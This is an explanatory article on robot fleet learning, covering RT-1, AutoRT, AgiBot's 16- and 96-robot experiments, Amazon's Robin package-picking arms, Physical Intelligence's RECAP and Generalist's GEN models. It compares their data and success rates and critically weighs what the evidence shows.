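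X's *Everyday Robots* describes the same event as the technology moving into Google DeepMind's robotics work, where the hardware continued to support research. According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Google DeepMind has since released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models that can control a whole humanoid but is still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

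Wessling and Morris both present the closure as a cost cut, while X gives no reason for it. Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024) quotes Brøndmo's later argument that the work needed more patience than venture-funded startups have had. The closure ended a seven-year project and stopped the weekly rounds of a fleet that was meant to improve with use.

### RT-1: people show the robots what to do

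Another Google project, *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022), had already used the same type of robot to train a policy purely on human demonstrations. The researchers used 13 robots to collect about 130,000 episodes over 17 months, covering 744 instructions such as "place water bottle upright". Each robot drove to its station and gave a person instructions on which task to demonstrate and how to rearrange the objects first. The person then guided the arm with two virtual-reality controllers.

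This produced about 590 episodes per robot per month, compared with 6,750 in the waste-sorting practice room. But the episodes were more varied, and every recorded one showed a success whose actions the model could copy. RT-1 carried out 97% of the instructions it had trained on and 76% of new ones that recombined familiar actions and objects. It succeeded 59% of the time with unfamiliar backgrounds, such as a new kitchen or a patterned tablecloth.

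Brohan and colleagues then removed parts of the data to see what mattered most. In the table, "new conditions" is the average over new instructions, extra clutter and new backgrounds.

| Episodes kept | Tasks kept | Familiar instructions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| 51% | 100% | 71% | 50% |
| 22% | 100% | 59% | 29% |
| 97% | 75% | 86% | 54% |

Dropping a quarter of the tasks, which accounted for only 3% of the episodes, hurt performance in new conditions almost as much as dropping half of the episodes. The tests were small, but the result fits what happened to the waste sorters. A fleet that repeats the same few tasks gains less from each extra hour than its total operating time suggests.

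RT-1 could also learn from data collected by a different type of robot. Brohan and colleagues added 209,000 successful grasps from QT-Opt's arms to the training data and tested the policy on picking objects from a bin. Its success rate rose from 22% to 39% over 72 trials, while its performance on the original tasks fell by two percentage points. A policy trained only on the arms' data had a 0% success rate, so the data helped only when combined with recordings from the robot performing the task.

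Because the policy relied on demonstrations, it might never do better than the people it copied. It also could not produce a motion missing from the recordings, and collecting more recordings took more people.

### AutoRT: language models hand out the work

To get variety without a person at every robot, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, let AI models choose the tasks. They used 53 robots over seven months in four buildings, with a little over 20 running at the same time, and collected 77,000 episodes. An episode went as follows:

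1. The robot drove to a place where there were objects to handle.
2. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and produces text, described the scene and listed the objects.
3. A language model proposed tasks, following written rules against handling sharp objects or approaching people, for example.
4. The language model checked its proposals, rejected unsuitable ones and assigned the others to a method of control.
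5. The robot attempted one of the accepted tasks, and software scored how different the recording looked from earlier data.

One person could supervise three to five robots, or up to eight if the robots stayed in one place. The results depended heavily on who or what controlled them.

| Control | Episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted picking | 73,293 | 21% |
| A person by remote control | 3,060 | 82% |
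| RT-2, a learned policy | 936 | 4.7% |

RT-2, a successor to RT-1, had also learned from text and images on the internet. Its 4.7% success rate is another case of distribution shift, since the rooms and objects differed greatly from those in its training data. Ahn and colleagues responded by using it less, so 95% of the episodes came from a script that could only pick things up. The fleet received more than 6,650 different instructions, but most of the recordings showed much the same movement.

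People were also still needed for safety. In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, 31 were unsuitable. The language model's check caught 17 of them, and the human operators rejected the other 14.

Ahn and colleagues tested the value of the data by training RT-1 further on an equal mixture of its old demonstrations and the new episodes. Picking up objects from different heights improved from 0 to 3 successes in 24 attempts, and wiping improved from 1 to 3 in 10. With only the remote-controlled episodes added, picking stayed at 0, so the script's clumsy attempts had some value, but the gains are too small to support a stronger conclusion.

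AutoRT also never sent the retrained RT-1 back to the fleet to collect the next batch of data, a step the waste-sorting project had repeated every week. As a result, nobody could see the retrained model's new mistakes and correct them. Ahn and colleagues expected that the best results would require data collection and the policy to develop together.

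## Experiments with 16 and 96 two-armed robots in 2026

In 2026, researchers at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot and its partners sent out new versions of a policy while the fleet was still practicing, which AutoRT had not done. *SOP* (2026) describes their system. Each robot uploads an episode when it ends, a central program trains on a mixture of new and older episodes, and the robots download the latest policy within seconds or tens of seconds. They switch to the new policy only between episodes.

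One of the training methods was HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), in which a person takes over only when the robot is about to fail instead of labeling every situation. In tests with one, two and four robots, the time needed to reach a given success rate fell roughly in proportion to the number of robots. This is direct evidence that more robots can make learning faster, but only for very small fleets. The larger experiments that followed did not repeat the test.

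AGIBOT also claimed that three hours of on-policy experience improved performance by about 30%, while 80 more hours of expert data added only about 4%. That fits with QT-Opt, where a small number of on-policy grasps helped more than a large number of older ones. But the 80 hours were added to existing expert data, so one would expect each extra hour to add little.

### Sixteen robots, eight tasks, one policy

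*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended this system to 16 two-armed robots. Four of them did four grocery restocking tasks: filling shelves, correcting misplaced items, stocking a freezer with doors, and stocking an open cooler. The other 12 worked in groups of three on brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes into a box. These longer tasks have five to eight steps and take three to five minutes. A single policy learned all eight tasks.

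The team already had 652.5 hours of recordings. About half were demonstrations, and another 128 hours came from earlier policies, including their failures. In the remaining 188 hours, operators had deliberately explored ways the task could go wrong. About a third of the collection therefore showed failures, which a policy trained by imitation can't use.

To learn from all of it, Wang and colleagues trained a Q-function, as in QT-Opt. Each action is a one-second sequence of motor commands, and the reward is 1 when an episode ends in success and 0 otherwise. Training therefore has to credit early actions for a success that can come hundreds of actions later. With QT-Opt's discount of 0.9 per action, a success four minutes ahead would be worth practically nothing. Wang and colleagues discounted by 0.9999 for each thirtieth of a second, so that success keeps about half its value.

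To avoid the overestimates that QT-Opt had struggled with, Wang and colleagues did not search for the action with the highest Q-value in the next situation. They looked at how good the recorded actions in such situations were. A second network predicts the whole spread of their Q-values, and training uses one point in that spread:

Q(s, a) = r + γ³⁰ · V(s′)

where γ is 0.9999, the exponent covers the 30 time steps in one action, and V(s′) is a quantile. At a quantile level of 0.6, for example, 60% of the recorded actions in situation s′ have a Q-value no higher than V(s′).

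Suppose the data contains ten attempts to grasp a teapot from about the same position. Seven went badly and have a Q-value of 0.3, and three went well and have a Q-value of 0.8. The average is 0.45, which isn't close to the value of any attempt. A quantile level above 0.7 gives 0.8, which is reasonable because the robot can repeat what worked. A lower level gives 0.3, which is safer if the three good results might have been luck.

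The level depends on how sure the network is:

level = base − 0.3 × uncertainty

Uncertainty is 0 if the network predicts a single value and 1 if it assigns every value the same probability. The base was 0.6 for training on the old recordings and 0.9 once the fleet was running. In the teapot example, uncertainty is about 0.12, so the level is 0.57 in the first stage and 0.87 in the second, and V rises from 0.3 to 0.8. This optimism is less risky with a running fleet, because the robots soon try an overrated action and record the result. When Wang and colleagues replaced the predicted spread with a single number, the final score on the long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78.

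The next step is to make the policy choose the better actions. This policy starts from random numbers and adjusts them in several small steps until they form a usable sequence of commands. The Q-function shows how a slight change to the finished commands would raise their value, but passing that information back through all the steps is slow and unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore used a technique called Q-learning with adjoint matching, which works out a separate correction for each step. The corrections push the policy toward

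new probability of an action ∝ original probability × e^(Q/2)

where the original probability comes from the policy trained on demonstrations. Under this formula, an action rated 0.9 becomes 22% more likely relative to one rated 0.5. That is a gentle push, but a robot makes about 240 such choices in four minutes. An action that the original policy would almost never take remains very unlikely, however highly the Q-function rates it.

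The training program sent out a new version of the policy every 50 training steps. In an eight-hour run with 16 robots, a finished episode typically became available for training in 41 seconds, and a new policy typically reached a robot in 38 seconds. By comparison, Google's waste-sorting robots had kept each policy for about a week.

### What four hours of practice added

Wang and colleagues let the fleet practice for four hours, which produced about 60 robot-hours of data. They compared the result with HG-DAgger and with RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence that alternates between collecting data and training.

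| Training | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| *Learning while Deploying*, old recordings only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| *Learning while Deploying*, with fleet practice | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The practice raised the average from 0.88 to 0.95, a little under two percentage points per hour of fleet time, or about a tenth of a point per robot-hour. The earlier improvement, from 0.76 to 0.88, used 316 hours of recordings beyond the demonstrations and halved the gap to a perfect score. The 60 hours of fresh practice then closed 58% of the remaining gap. Both the method and the data changed between the first two stages, so this isn't a clean comparison of old and new recordings, but the result is consistent with QT-Opt's.

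The 95% figure includes partial credit, so it is not the share of attempts that succeeded. Each grocery episode counted as a success or a failure, but on the long tasks evaluators gave each step 1 point for a clean success, 0.5 if it had a minor flaw or needed one retry, and 0 if it failed. A robot that completes seven of eight steps but never serves the tea can therefore score 0.875. If a task has six steps and each independently succeeds 90% of the time, only 53% of episodes succeed from start to finish. The tables don't give the number of trials or a margin of error for the scores, so small differences between methods may not mean much.

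The comparison with HG-DAgger is more informative, because its robots also collected about 60 robot-hours of new data. HG-DAgger scored 0.60 on tea brewing, slightly below the 0.64 from demonstrations alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that people's corrections are inconsistent and cover too few situations. But HG-DAgger used only the demonstrations from the old recordings, while the new method also used the failures and the earlier policies' attempts, so the extra data could account for part of the new method's lead.

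AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes this as a step toward robots that keep improving in homes, shops and factories. In the experiment, people still stood by to take over when necessary, and Wang and colleagues note that their method does not explicitly model safety. They also used 16 robots throughout the main test, so the test did not measure what a larger fleet would add.

### Teaching the 96-robot fleet

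The 96-robot project did vary the size of the fleet. Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI released it on 30 October 2026. *Learning from Fleet Experience* calls its approach Collective Experience Learning. The robots learned five tasks, with a separate policy for each: arranging flowers in a vase, folding T-shirts, plugging in a phone charger, screwing together a stool, and packing a phone with its accessories into a box.

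The project began with a lot of human teaching, although the headline of 紫牛新闻's *机器人不用人教了，96台“教学相长”把活干成？* (2026) announced that robots no longer need people to teach them. The researchers first trained each policy on demonstrations and then used HG-DAgger, with operators correcting several robots in parallel. For phone packaging, this second stage produced 978 successful episodes, and a person was in control for 58% of the recorded time. For flowers, the share was 75%. The researchers trained only on action sequences that the operator had controlled throughout, and they dropped the first moments after each takeover, when people tend to hesitate or move abruptly.

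Only after this did the robots learn from their own episodes. The last column below gives results for the largest fleet on each task.

| Task | Largest fleet | After demonstrations | After human corrections | After learning from own episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arranging | 16 | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Clothes folding | 16 | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% |
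| Stool assembly | 32 | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% |
| Average | | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% |

Human corrections raised the success rate by 45 percentage points on average, and the fleet's own episodes then added 16. The second gain looks more impressive when measured by failures, which fell from 19% to 2.7%. The failure rate is probably the more important measure for a company that wants to use the robots, because someone has to deal with each failure. But the robots began that last stage with a policy that already worked four times out of five, and the experiment does not show how much the fleet's own episodes would have improved a much weaker one.

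The trained policies also beat six people who operated the robots by remote control, by an average of 16.7 points. The largest lead was 25.8 points, on phone charging, though 紫牛新闻 reported 16.7 as the largest. The operators were working through a robot's arms and cameras, and would surely do better with their own hands. Their skill also varied a lot. On phone packaging, two of them each succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and another in only 5.

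### How a failure selects what to practice

Packing a phone takes two to three minutes, but the researchers assumed that whatever goes wrong usually does so shortly before the episode ends. They used that moment to search the successful episodes for similar ones:

1. Software discards the last third of a second of the failed episode, when the damage may already be done, and keeps up to three seconds before that.
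2. It converts each frame into a list of numbers. Some describe the images from the three cameras, and the rest give the positions of the robot's joints and grippers. The software scales the two parts to the same length, so that neither dominates the comparison.
3. It looks through every successful episode in the shared store for the stretch that best matches the failure.
4. It keeps the ten best matches, each from a different episode, and adds a second of recording before and after each one.
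5. Training then draws on the actions in these stretches more often.

The third step has to allow for robots moving at different speeds. The software matches the frames in order, and after each match, it moves one or two frames ahead in the successful episode. It finds the best match with the rule

D(i, j) = d(i, j) + the smaller of D(i−1, j−1) and D(i−1, j−2)

where d(i, j) is the difference between frame i of the failure and frame j of the success, and D(i, j) is the lowest total difference for all frames up to that point. The match can start anywhere in the successful episode. In one example, a robot failed to grasp the corner of a T-shirt, and the search found the same fold in episodes with shirts of other colors.

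For the fifth step, every recorded action sequence has a weight that determines how often training uses it. After each search, the software updates the weights:

new weight = 0.88 × old weight + share of the sequence inside a retrieved stretch

A new sequence starts with a weight of 0.5. Its weight rises to 1.44 if it lies entirely inside a retrieved stretch and falls to 0.44 otherwise, so training uses a retrieved sequence about 3.3 times as often as one that was not retrieved. A sequence that every search retrieves approaches a weight of 8.3. Once the robots stop failing at that point in the task, its weight falls and training shifts to other problems.

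The paper also gives a mathematical argument for this, using a simplified model of a task with several stages that must all succeed. In the model, the benefit of training on a successful example of a stage is proportional to the square of that stage's failure rate, so an example from a stage that fails 20% of the time is worth four times as much as one from a stage that fails 10% of the time. The proof covers only a single small update, using successes from the current policy. It also implies that imitating those successes without selection should help, but less.

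In practice, with 16 robots on phone packaging, the full method raised success from 79.2% to 86.7%, but imitating successful sequences drawn at random, without selection, lowered it to 64.2%. The conditions of the proof did not hold, because the store contained episodes from older versions of the policy and training made many updates instead of one.

The method was sensitive to other settings too. Success was 57.5% without the extra second on each side of a match and 70.8% when the weights faded faster. Sending out a new policy every 500 training steps worked better than every 1,500 (80.0%) or every 100 (75.0%). Wang and colleagues sent theirs out every 50 steps with good results, so the best interval probably depends on the training method. Altogether, four of the six variations did worse than the starting policy. The full method's gain at this fleet size was only nine more successes in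 120 trials, which could be chance.

### What larger fleets added

The evidence is much stronger for larger fleets. The researchers repeated the phone-packaging training with six fleet sizes, each time starting from the same policy, which had succeeded in 95 of 120 trials (79.2%).

| Robots | Success rate | Failures in 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% | 59 |
| 8 | 70.8% | 35 |
| 16 | 86.7% | 16 |
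| 32 | 92.5% | 9 |
| 64 | 95.0% | 6 |
| 96 | 98.3% | 2 |

Fleets of four and eight robots made the policy worse. The smallest fleet also made it worse on each of the other tasks, though only by two or three trials for flowers and clothes. The researchers suggest that a small fleet's successes may be too similar to cover the various ways the policy fails. The search always returns the closest matches it has, even if none is close.

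Across the whole table, each doubling of the fleet roughly halved the failures. A power law fitted to the six points has an exponent of about −1, compared with −0.48 for the grasping arms of 2016. Without the last point, which depends on just two failures, the exponent is about −0.86, still a steep improvement. The two projects differ in many ways, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

The 98.3% success rate for 96 robots is also imprecise because it comes from only 120 trials. With 118 successes, the 95% confidence interval is 94.1% to 99.5% (calculated with the Wilson formula), so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 17 to about one in 200. The improvement from 16 robots to 96 is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between six failures with 64 robots and two with 96 could easily be due to chance.

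All of these trials used the two robots that had supplied no training data, and individual robots can differ a lot. During the 96-robot run, two neighboring robots succeeded in most of their episodes, while another pair failed in most. The test also used the same tasks the robots had practiced, with the same steps in the same order. The 98.3% therefore measures how reliably two more robots of the same model can pack phones, and does not show that the fleet could learn new tasks more easily.

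孙, 张 and colleagues (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua, in *百台机器人如何“向同伴学习”？*, that success rose from 86.7% to 98.3% "in the same training time". Each robot practiced for the same length of time, about a working day, so 96 robots collected roughly six times as much data as 16. The researchers never let 16 robots practice for six days, so the experiment can't show whether the larger fleet only saved five days or achieved a success rate that 16 robots could not have reached with more time, perhaps because its data was more varied.

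The larger fleet could also draw on more stored episodes. The listed settings provide one training program for every four robots, and each program stores up to 350,000 frames, or about 100 phone-packaging episodes. The search could therefore use about 400 successful episodes at a time with 16 robots and about 2,400 with 96. Part of the gain could come from this larger store, which a small fleet could also build by practicing longer and keeping more of its recordings.

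### Why human corrections helped less in larger fleets

The researchers also varied the number of robots during the earlier stage with HG-DAgger.

| Task | 1 robot | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arranging | 85.8% | 90.8% | 98.3% | not tested |
| Clothes folding | 76.7% | 80.8% | 85.8% | not tested |
| Phone charging | 0.8% | 59.2% | 59.2% | not tested |
| Stool assembly | 1.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 63.3% |
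| Phone packaging | 1.7% | 32.5% | 65.0% | 67.5% |

Corrections on a single robot could sharply reduce success. On stool assembly, it fell from 63.3% after demonstrations to 1.7%. The researchers think the policy may have adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Using more robots fixed this, but on the three harder tasks, the improvement then leveled off or reversed. The researchers write that this may be because people can monitor only so many robots properly, or because the data itself changed as the fleet grew, but they did not test either explanation.

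This limit may not hold for every task. For phone packaging, the researchers trained a policy on the combined corrections from all four fleet sizes. Since each robot had practiced for the same time, this was equivalent to the data from 29 robots. Success rose to 79.2%, from 67.5% for the 16-robot run alone, so more corrections still helped. On phone charging and stool assembly, combining the data made almost no difference compared with the best single run.

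The experiments also leave open whether the fleet's own episodes are better training material than corrections, because the researchers never tried HG-DAgger with more than 16 robots and the later stage started from a much better policy. The comparison with RECAP, which reached 75.0% on phone packaging, is also uneven. The researchers ran RECAP for a single round with 458 newly collected episodes, while the 96 robots recorded 9,834 in a day. The stronger argument for learning from the fleet's own episodes is practical, since someone who only labels the result does not need to be able to pack a phone by remote control.

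### Faults, resets and the people around the robots

With 96 robots, something is nearly always broken. In the day-long run, the researchers counted 30 faults on 22 robots. Nineteen began with a computer or network problem, nine began with the robot's hardware, and two happened because a robot was not ready. Sometimes several robots stopped together. For instance, four lost their control software within two minutes because a computer ran out of memory. If each such cluster counts as one event, a new fault occurred every 22 minutes.

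The robots lost only 1.3% of their time to faults, because the system restarted each affected robot individually while the others continued. A restarted robot lost its unfinished episode, but nothing had to be cleaned up in the cloud because the episode had not yet left the site. The system also labeled every message with the process that had sent it, to keep a restarted robot from carrying out a command calculated for its position before the fault.

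The researchers used the recorded timings to estimate how many episodes the fleet would have collected with simpler systems. If every fault had stopped the whole fleet for five minutes, it would have collected 86% as many episodes as it did. If every robot had needed to finish an episode before each policy update, it would have collected 33% as many, mainly because some episodes and pauses last much longer than others.

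A simple formula shows how the cost of restarting everything grows with the fleet:

share of time available = 1 / (1 + N × λ × t)

Here N is the number of robots, λ is the rate of fault events per robot (0.0288 an hour) and t is the time a restart takes. If a restart takes five minutes, 96 robots would be available 81% of the time and 1,024 robots only 29%. If each robot restarts separately, the expected loss stays at 1.3% at any fleet size. This assumes that robots fail independently and that the cloud servers and the network connection keep working, which one day at one site is not enough to test.

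The robots probably lost far more time waiting for people than to faults. Outside the operators' lunch break, when the whole fleet stopped for an hour, an average of only 65 of the 96 robots were moving. Faults accounted for about one percentage point of the 32% of robot time that was idle, and most of the rest was presumably spent waiting for people to reset the scene and label the result. Collective Experience Learning removed the need for an expert to demonstrate or correct the actions in this stage, but someone still had to judge the outcome of each of the 9,834 episodes and put the phone, charger and manual back in place.

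## Robots at work in warehouses and other businesses

The 96-robot fleet packed phones for practice, and people unpacked them after every episode. A robot doing commercial work handles new objects all day, and the company that owns it can record the results at little extra cost. Whether the robot improves depends on what the company does with those recordings.

### Amazon's package-picking arms

Robin, short for Robot Induction, is Amazon's fleet of robotic arms that lift packages one at a time from a pile on a conveyor belt. Each arm sets the package on a small mobile robot, which carries it to the right drop point. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fleet handled up to five million packages a day. By September 2023, it was handling up to six million a day and had handled more than two billion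 in total, according to the same group's *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (2023).

The arms hold packages with suction cups, and a pile offers many places to put them. Engineers first ranked the options with hand-written rules. The arm took packages with nothing on top of them first, then those that lay highest, and it preferred spots near the middle of a package where many cups could touch it. These rules work for ordinary piles, but a high package may also be tall and unstable. Li and colleagues therefore trained a model on the fleet's own results:

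1. For each pick, the system stores camera and depth images, the position of the cups, and whether the package reached the mobile robot.
2. Engineers selected about 395,000 picks from hundreds of workcells. Only about 6% of ordinary picks failed, so they included extra failures, to bring the share up to 15%.
3. Software reduces each pick to a set of measurements, such as the package's height, how flat it is, how many cups touch it and how squarely they meet the surface.
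4. A model made of nearly 7,000 small decision trees learns to predict the probability of success from these measurements.
5. On the job, the model scores the possible picks. The arm makes the highest-rated one that it can reach without a collision.

The model only selects where to pick, and conventional software still plans the movement. To measure the benefit, Li and colleagues ran several ranking methods across the working fleet, with about 1.16 million picks per method.

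| Ranking of packages | Picks near the center | Picks anywhere on the package |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 92.28% | 90.57% |
| Rules first, model to break ties | 92.78% | not tested |
| Model alone | 93.73% | 93.10% |

For picks near the center, the model cut failures by about a fifth, from 7.7% to 6.3%. Most of that gain came only when the engineers dropped all their rules for ranking packages. In a separate test with about 180,000 picks, using the model to break ties raised success from 95.02% to 96.20%. In everyday production, the success rate was 98%. Conditions evidently differed, so only the comparisons within each test measure the benefit of learning.

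The training used very little of the fleet's experience. The arms handle five million packages a day, so the 395,000 picks in the training set amount to less than two hours of work. Even with a success rate of 98%, the arms fail 100,000 times a day, more than all the failures in the training set.

Li and colleagues reported that newer data improved the model, but the evidence is mixed. They scored each model by how often it rated a random successful pick above a random failed one, so guessing would score 0.5. On picks near the center, the score rose from 0.725 with older data to 0.755 with newer data. But the newer set was also much larger, and on picks from all over the package the two did about equally well, with 0.807 for the older data and 0.802 for the newer. Replacing about a tenth of the newer picks with ones at random positions raised the 0.802 to 0.848. QT-Opt had also learned poorly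 from a rigid script.

Data from more picks also cannot make up for missing measurements. Many of the failures that the model did not predict came from worn or broken suction cups, and its inputs did not include the condition of the cups.

A later method adjusts the pick itself. In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 real picks, shifted and turned each one slightly in software, and used the existing model to score every change. This produced nearly 28,000 training examples without further robot work, and a second model learned from them how to improve a proposed pick. In a comparison with a million picks per method, the share of packages that the arms failed to transfer again fell by about a fifth, from 2.23% to 1.80%. The arms lifted two or more packages at once slightly more often (0.89% instead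 of 0.84%), perhaps because a better grip also catches a neighboring package. These tests took place in workcells that resemble Amazon's production sites, so the gain for the working fleet is still unknown.

The 96-robot project ran 120 trials for each policy, too few to detect a difference of 0.43 percentage points. A company with a working fleet can detect and accumulate such small improvements, and this ability may be as valuable to it as the training data.

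### RECAP: marking actions as better or worse than expected

The company Physical Intelligence wants robots to learn whole movements from their work, not only where to pick. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's method, RECAP, which the Chinese teams of 2026 used for comparison.

The model, π*0.6, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands for two arms. Before learning any of the test tasks, it trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robots. RECAP adds a second network, the value function, which uses the same images to estimate how many steps the robot still needs to finish. It trains on recorded episodes. If a robot finished folding a shirt 400 steps after a certain image, the correct value for that image is −400. Images from failed episodes get a much lower value.

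The software then compares the estimates before and after a stretch of movement:

advantage = value after − value before − number of steps taken

Suppose the value is −1,000 when a robot reaches for a sleeve, which means another 20 seconds of work at 50 commands a second. If the value is −900 after 50 steps, the advantage is −900 + 1,000 − 50 = 50, because the robot has done in 50 steps what would normally take 100. If the sleeve slips and the value instead drops to −1,100 over those 50 steps, the advantage is −150.

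Each recorded action gets a text label, "Advantage: positive" if its advantage is above a threshold for the task and "Advantage: negative" if it isn't. Corrections by a person always get the positive label. The policy trains on all the labeled recordings, and when the robot is working, the policy always receives the positive label.

Suppose that in the recordings, a robot grips a shirt by the cuff 80% of the time and by the seam 20% of the time, and that a quarter of the cuff grips and all of the seam grips have a positive label. Half of the positive grips are then at the seam, so a policy that receives the positive label will grip the seam about half the time instead of a fifth. This policy also trains on the bad grips, whereas the 96-robot project never trained on actions from failed episodes.

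Each round adds new attempts to all the earlier data for the task. Amin and colleagues then retrain the value function and the policy, starting from the general model rather than the latest version, because errors could otherwise build up over several rounds.

| Task | New attempts per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | 50% more successes per hour |
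| Assembling boxes | 600 without and 360 with corrections | Twice as many successes per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt to a strict standard | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

The success rate for the T-shirts and shorts passed 90% after the first round, and the second round mainly made the robot faster. For the boxes, output fell after the first round and rose only after the second, so a company that stopped after one round would have concluded that the method didn't work.

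By learning from their own experience, the robots more than doubled their successes per hour and roughly halved their failure rate on the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding many kinds of clothing. Their success rate exceeded 90% on every task except folding varied clothing, where Amin and colleagues measured success on button-up shirts. The researchers also report that one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and that others assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory.

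The company made these measurements itself, using human raters to judge the episodes. The training also needed people to label outcomes, correct some attempts and reset the scene. It used far less data than Robin's. Three hundred attempts, at the 200 seconds allowed for each, come to about 17 robot-hours. RECAP is good evidence that a few days of practice can improve a robot at a particular job, but it has not had the millions of repetitions that Robin has.

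Amin and colleagues wrote that a next step would be to update the policy continuously while the robots collect data. The 16-robot and 96-robot systems of 2026 trained this way.

### Half a million hours from people's hands

Generalist, a startup whose founders came from Google DeepMind and Boston Dynamics, collects most of its experience without robots. It has sent thousands of grippers to people around the world, who wear them like gloves to record tasks such as tightening zip ties or opening bags of chips, according to The Daily Upside's *Can $2 Billion Startup Generalist AI Solve the Robot Training Conundrum?* (2026). The grippers resemble the hands of the company's robots, so the recordings show movements that a robot could make.

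In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* claimed 270,000 hours of such data, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. Google's waste-sorting robots had gathered 9,527 hours in two years. People can collect data at this scale because it is easy to add more of them. If 250 people each recorded for 40 hours a week, they would produce 10,000 hours a week.

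By April 2026 the company claimed over half a million hours. That total is consistent with steady growth of 10,000 hours a week over five months, so the acceleration it had announced in November was modest at most. In June, The Daily Upside still described 500,000 hours as a goal.

Generalist also claims a scaling law, a formula that predicts how performance improves with data:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

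D is the number of recorded action sequences in the general training data. L is the model's error in predicting the next action on a task after some extra training on it. D_c and α are constants that the company fits to its measurements. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would multiply the error by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79. The law held only for large enough models. Models with one billion parameters (adjustable numbers) stopped improving early, while those with six or seven billion kept improving.

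This is the same type of curve as the one for Google's grasping arms, but it measures errors in predicting recorded actions rather than failed grasps. A policy can predict a person's actions well and still fail because of distribution shift. Generalist reports that more general training also raised success rates on real robots, but the formula doesn't predict those rates. Neither result fully supports the company's statement that "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". In the company's own comparisons, the quality and diversity of data mattered more than the amount.

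The next model, GEN-1, came out in April 2026. Generalist says that it succeeded 99% of the time on tasks where GEN-0 managed 64% and a model without general training managed 19%. Each task needed about one hour of robot data. Those averages match the three tasks for which the company gives all three figures: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for GEN-0 and about the same for Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 on a similar box. GEN-1 learned from the robots' own practice as well as from people, and that practice contributed to its speed. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried fell short of 99%, and that others would need even higher reliability or speed to be useful.

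GEN-1.5 followed in August. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. With five minutes of demonstrations and ten small training adjustments, the average rose to 83%. The tasks included opening jars and taking money out of a wallet.

The single demonstration works much like an example in a chatbot prompt. It guides the robot's actions while it stays in the model's 30-second memory. As eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* points out, the model itself does not change, so this isn't lasting learning. It isn't fleet learning either, because a second robot gains nothing from what someone showed the first. The ten training adjustments do change the model, and a company could send the updated version to every robot.

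The figures for all three models come from Generalist's own tests. Humanoid.guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* noted that GEN-1.5 was announced without independent validation. The same caution applies to the company's long runs without human help, such as folding 200 boxes in a row. A robot that succeeded exactly 99% of the time would fold 200 in a row in only 13% of attempts, so this one was either more reliable, lucky, or able to recover from failed attempts by itself.

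### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, who helped to popularize cloud robotics, thinks that robots have far too little data. According to *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025), a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train large AI models. At 250 words a minute without a break, that would be some 13 trillion words. The largest robot data set at the time held about one year of recordings and had taken almost a year to collect. At that rate, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up.

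Goldberg finds simulation and online video unreliable as shortcuts for teaching robots to handle objects. Simulations get friction and small deformations slightly wrong, and an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot yet recover precise finger movements from it.

Goldberg proposes building useful robots first, with conventional engineering where learning is not yet reliable enough, and letting them collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, sells package-sorting machines of this kind. He says that the machines gathered 22 years of robot data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages, and that the data helped Ambi develop a machine that stacks packages. Goldberg expects learned systems to overtake conventional engineering eventually, so he disagrees with the optimists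 mainly about timing. He has a commercial interest in this debate, as do the people who sell humanoid robots.

Robin supports the first half of his proposal, because Amazon's engineers built a working system with hand-written rules, recorded the results and used them to replace some of the rules. Ambi's figures imply about seven seconds per package. If Robin's arms took the same time, their two billion packages would amount to about 440 years of experience, far more than Generalist claims.

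The second half of Goldberg's argument, that such fleets will lead to general-purpose robots, is harder to support. Robin's centuries of experience consist of one movement repeated two billion times, whereas Google's RT-1 needed a variety of tasks to do well in new conditions. Goldberg agrees that general-purpose robots need variety and expects companies to add it by expanding from one skill to a related one, but he gives few examples of this apart from Ambi's stacking machine.

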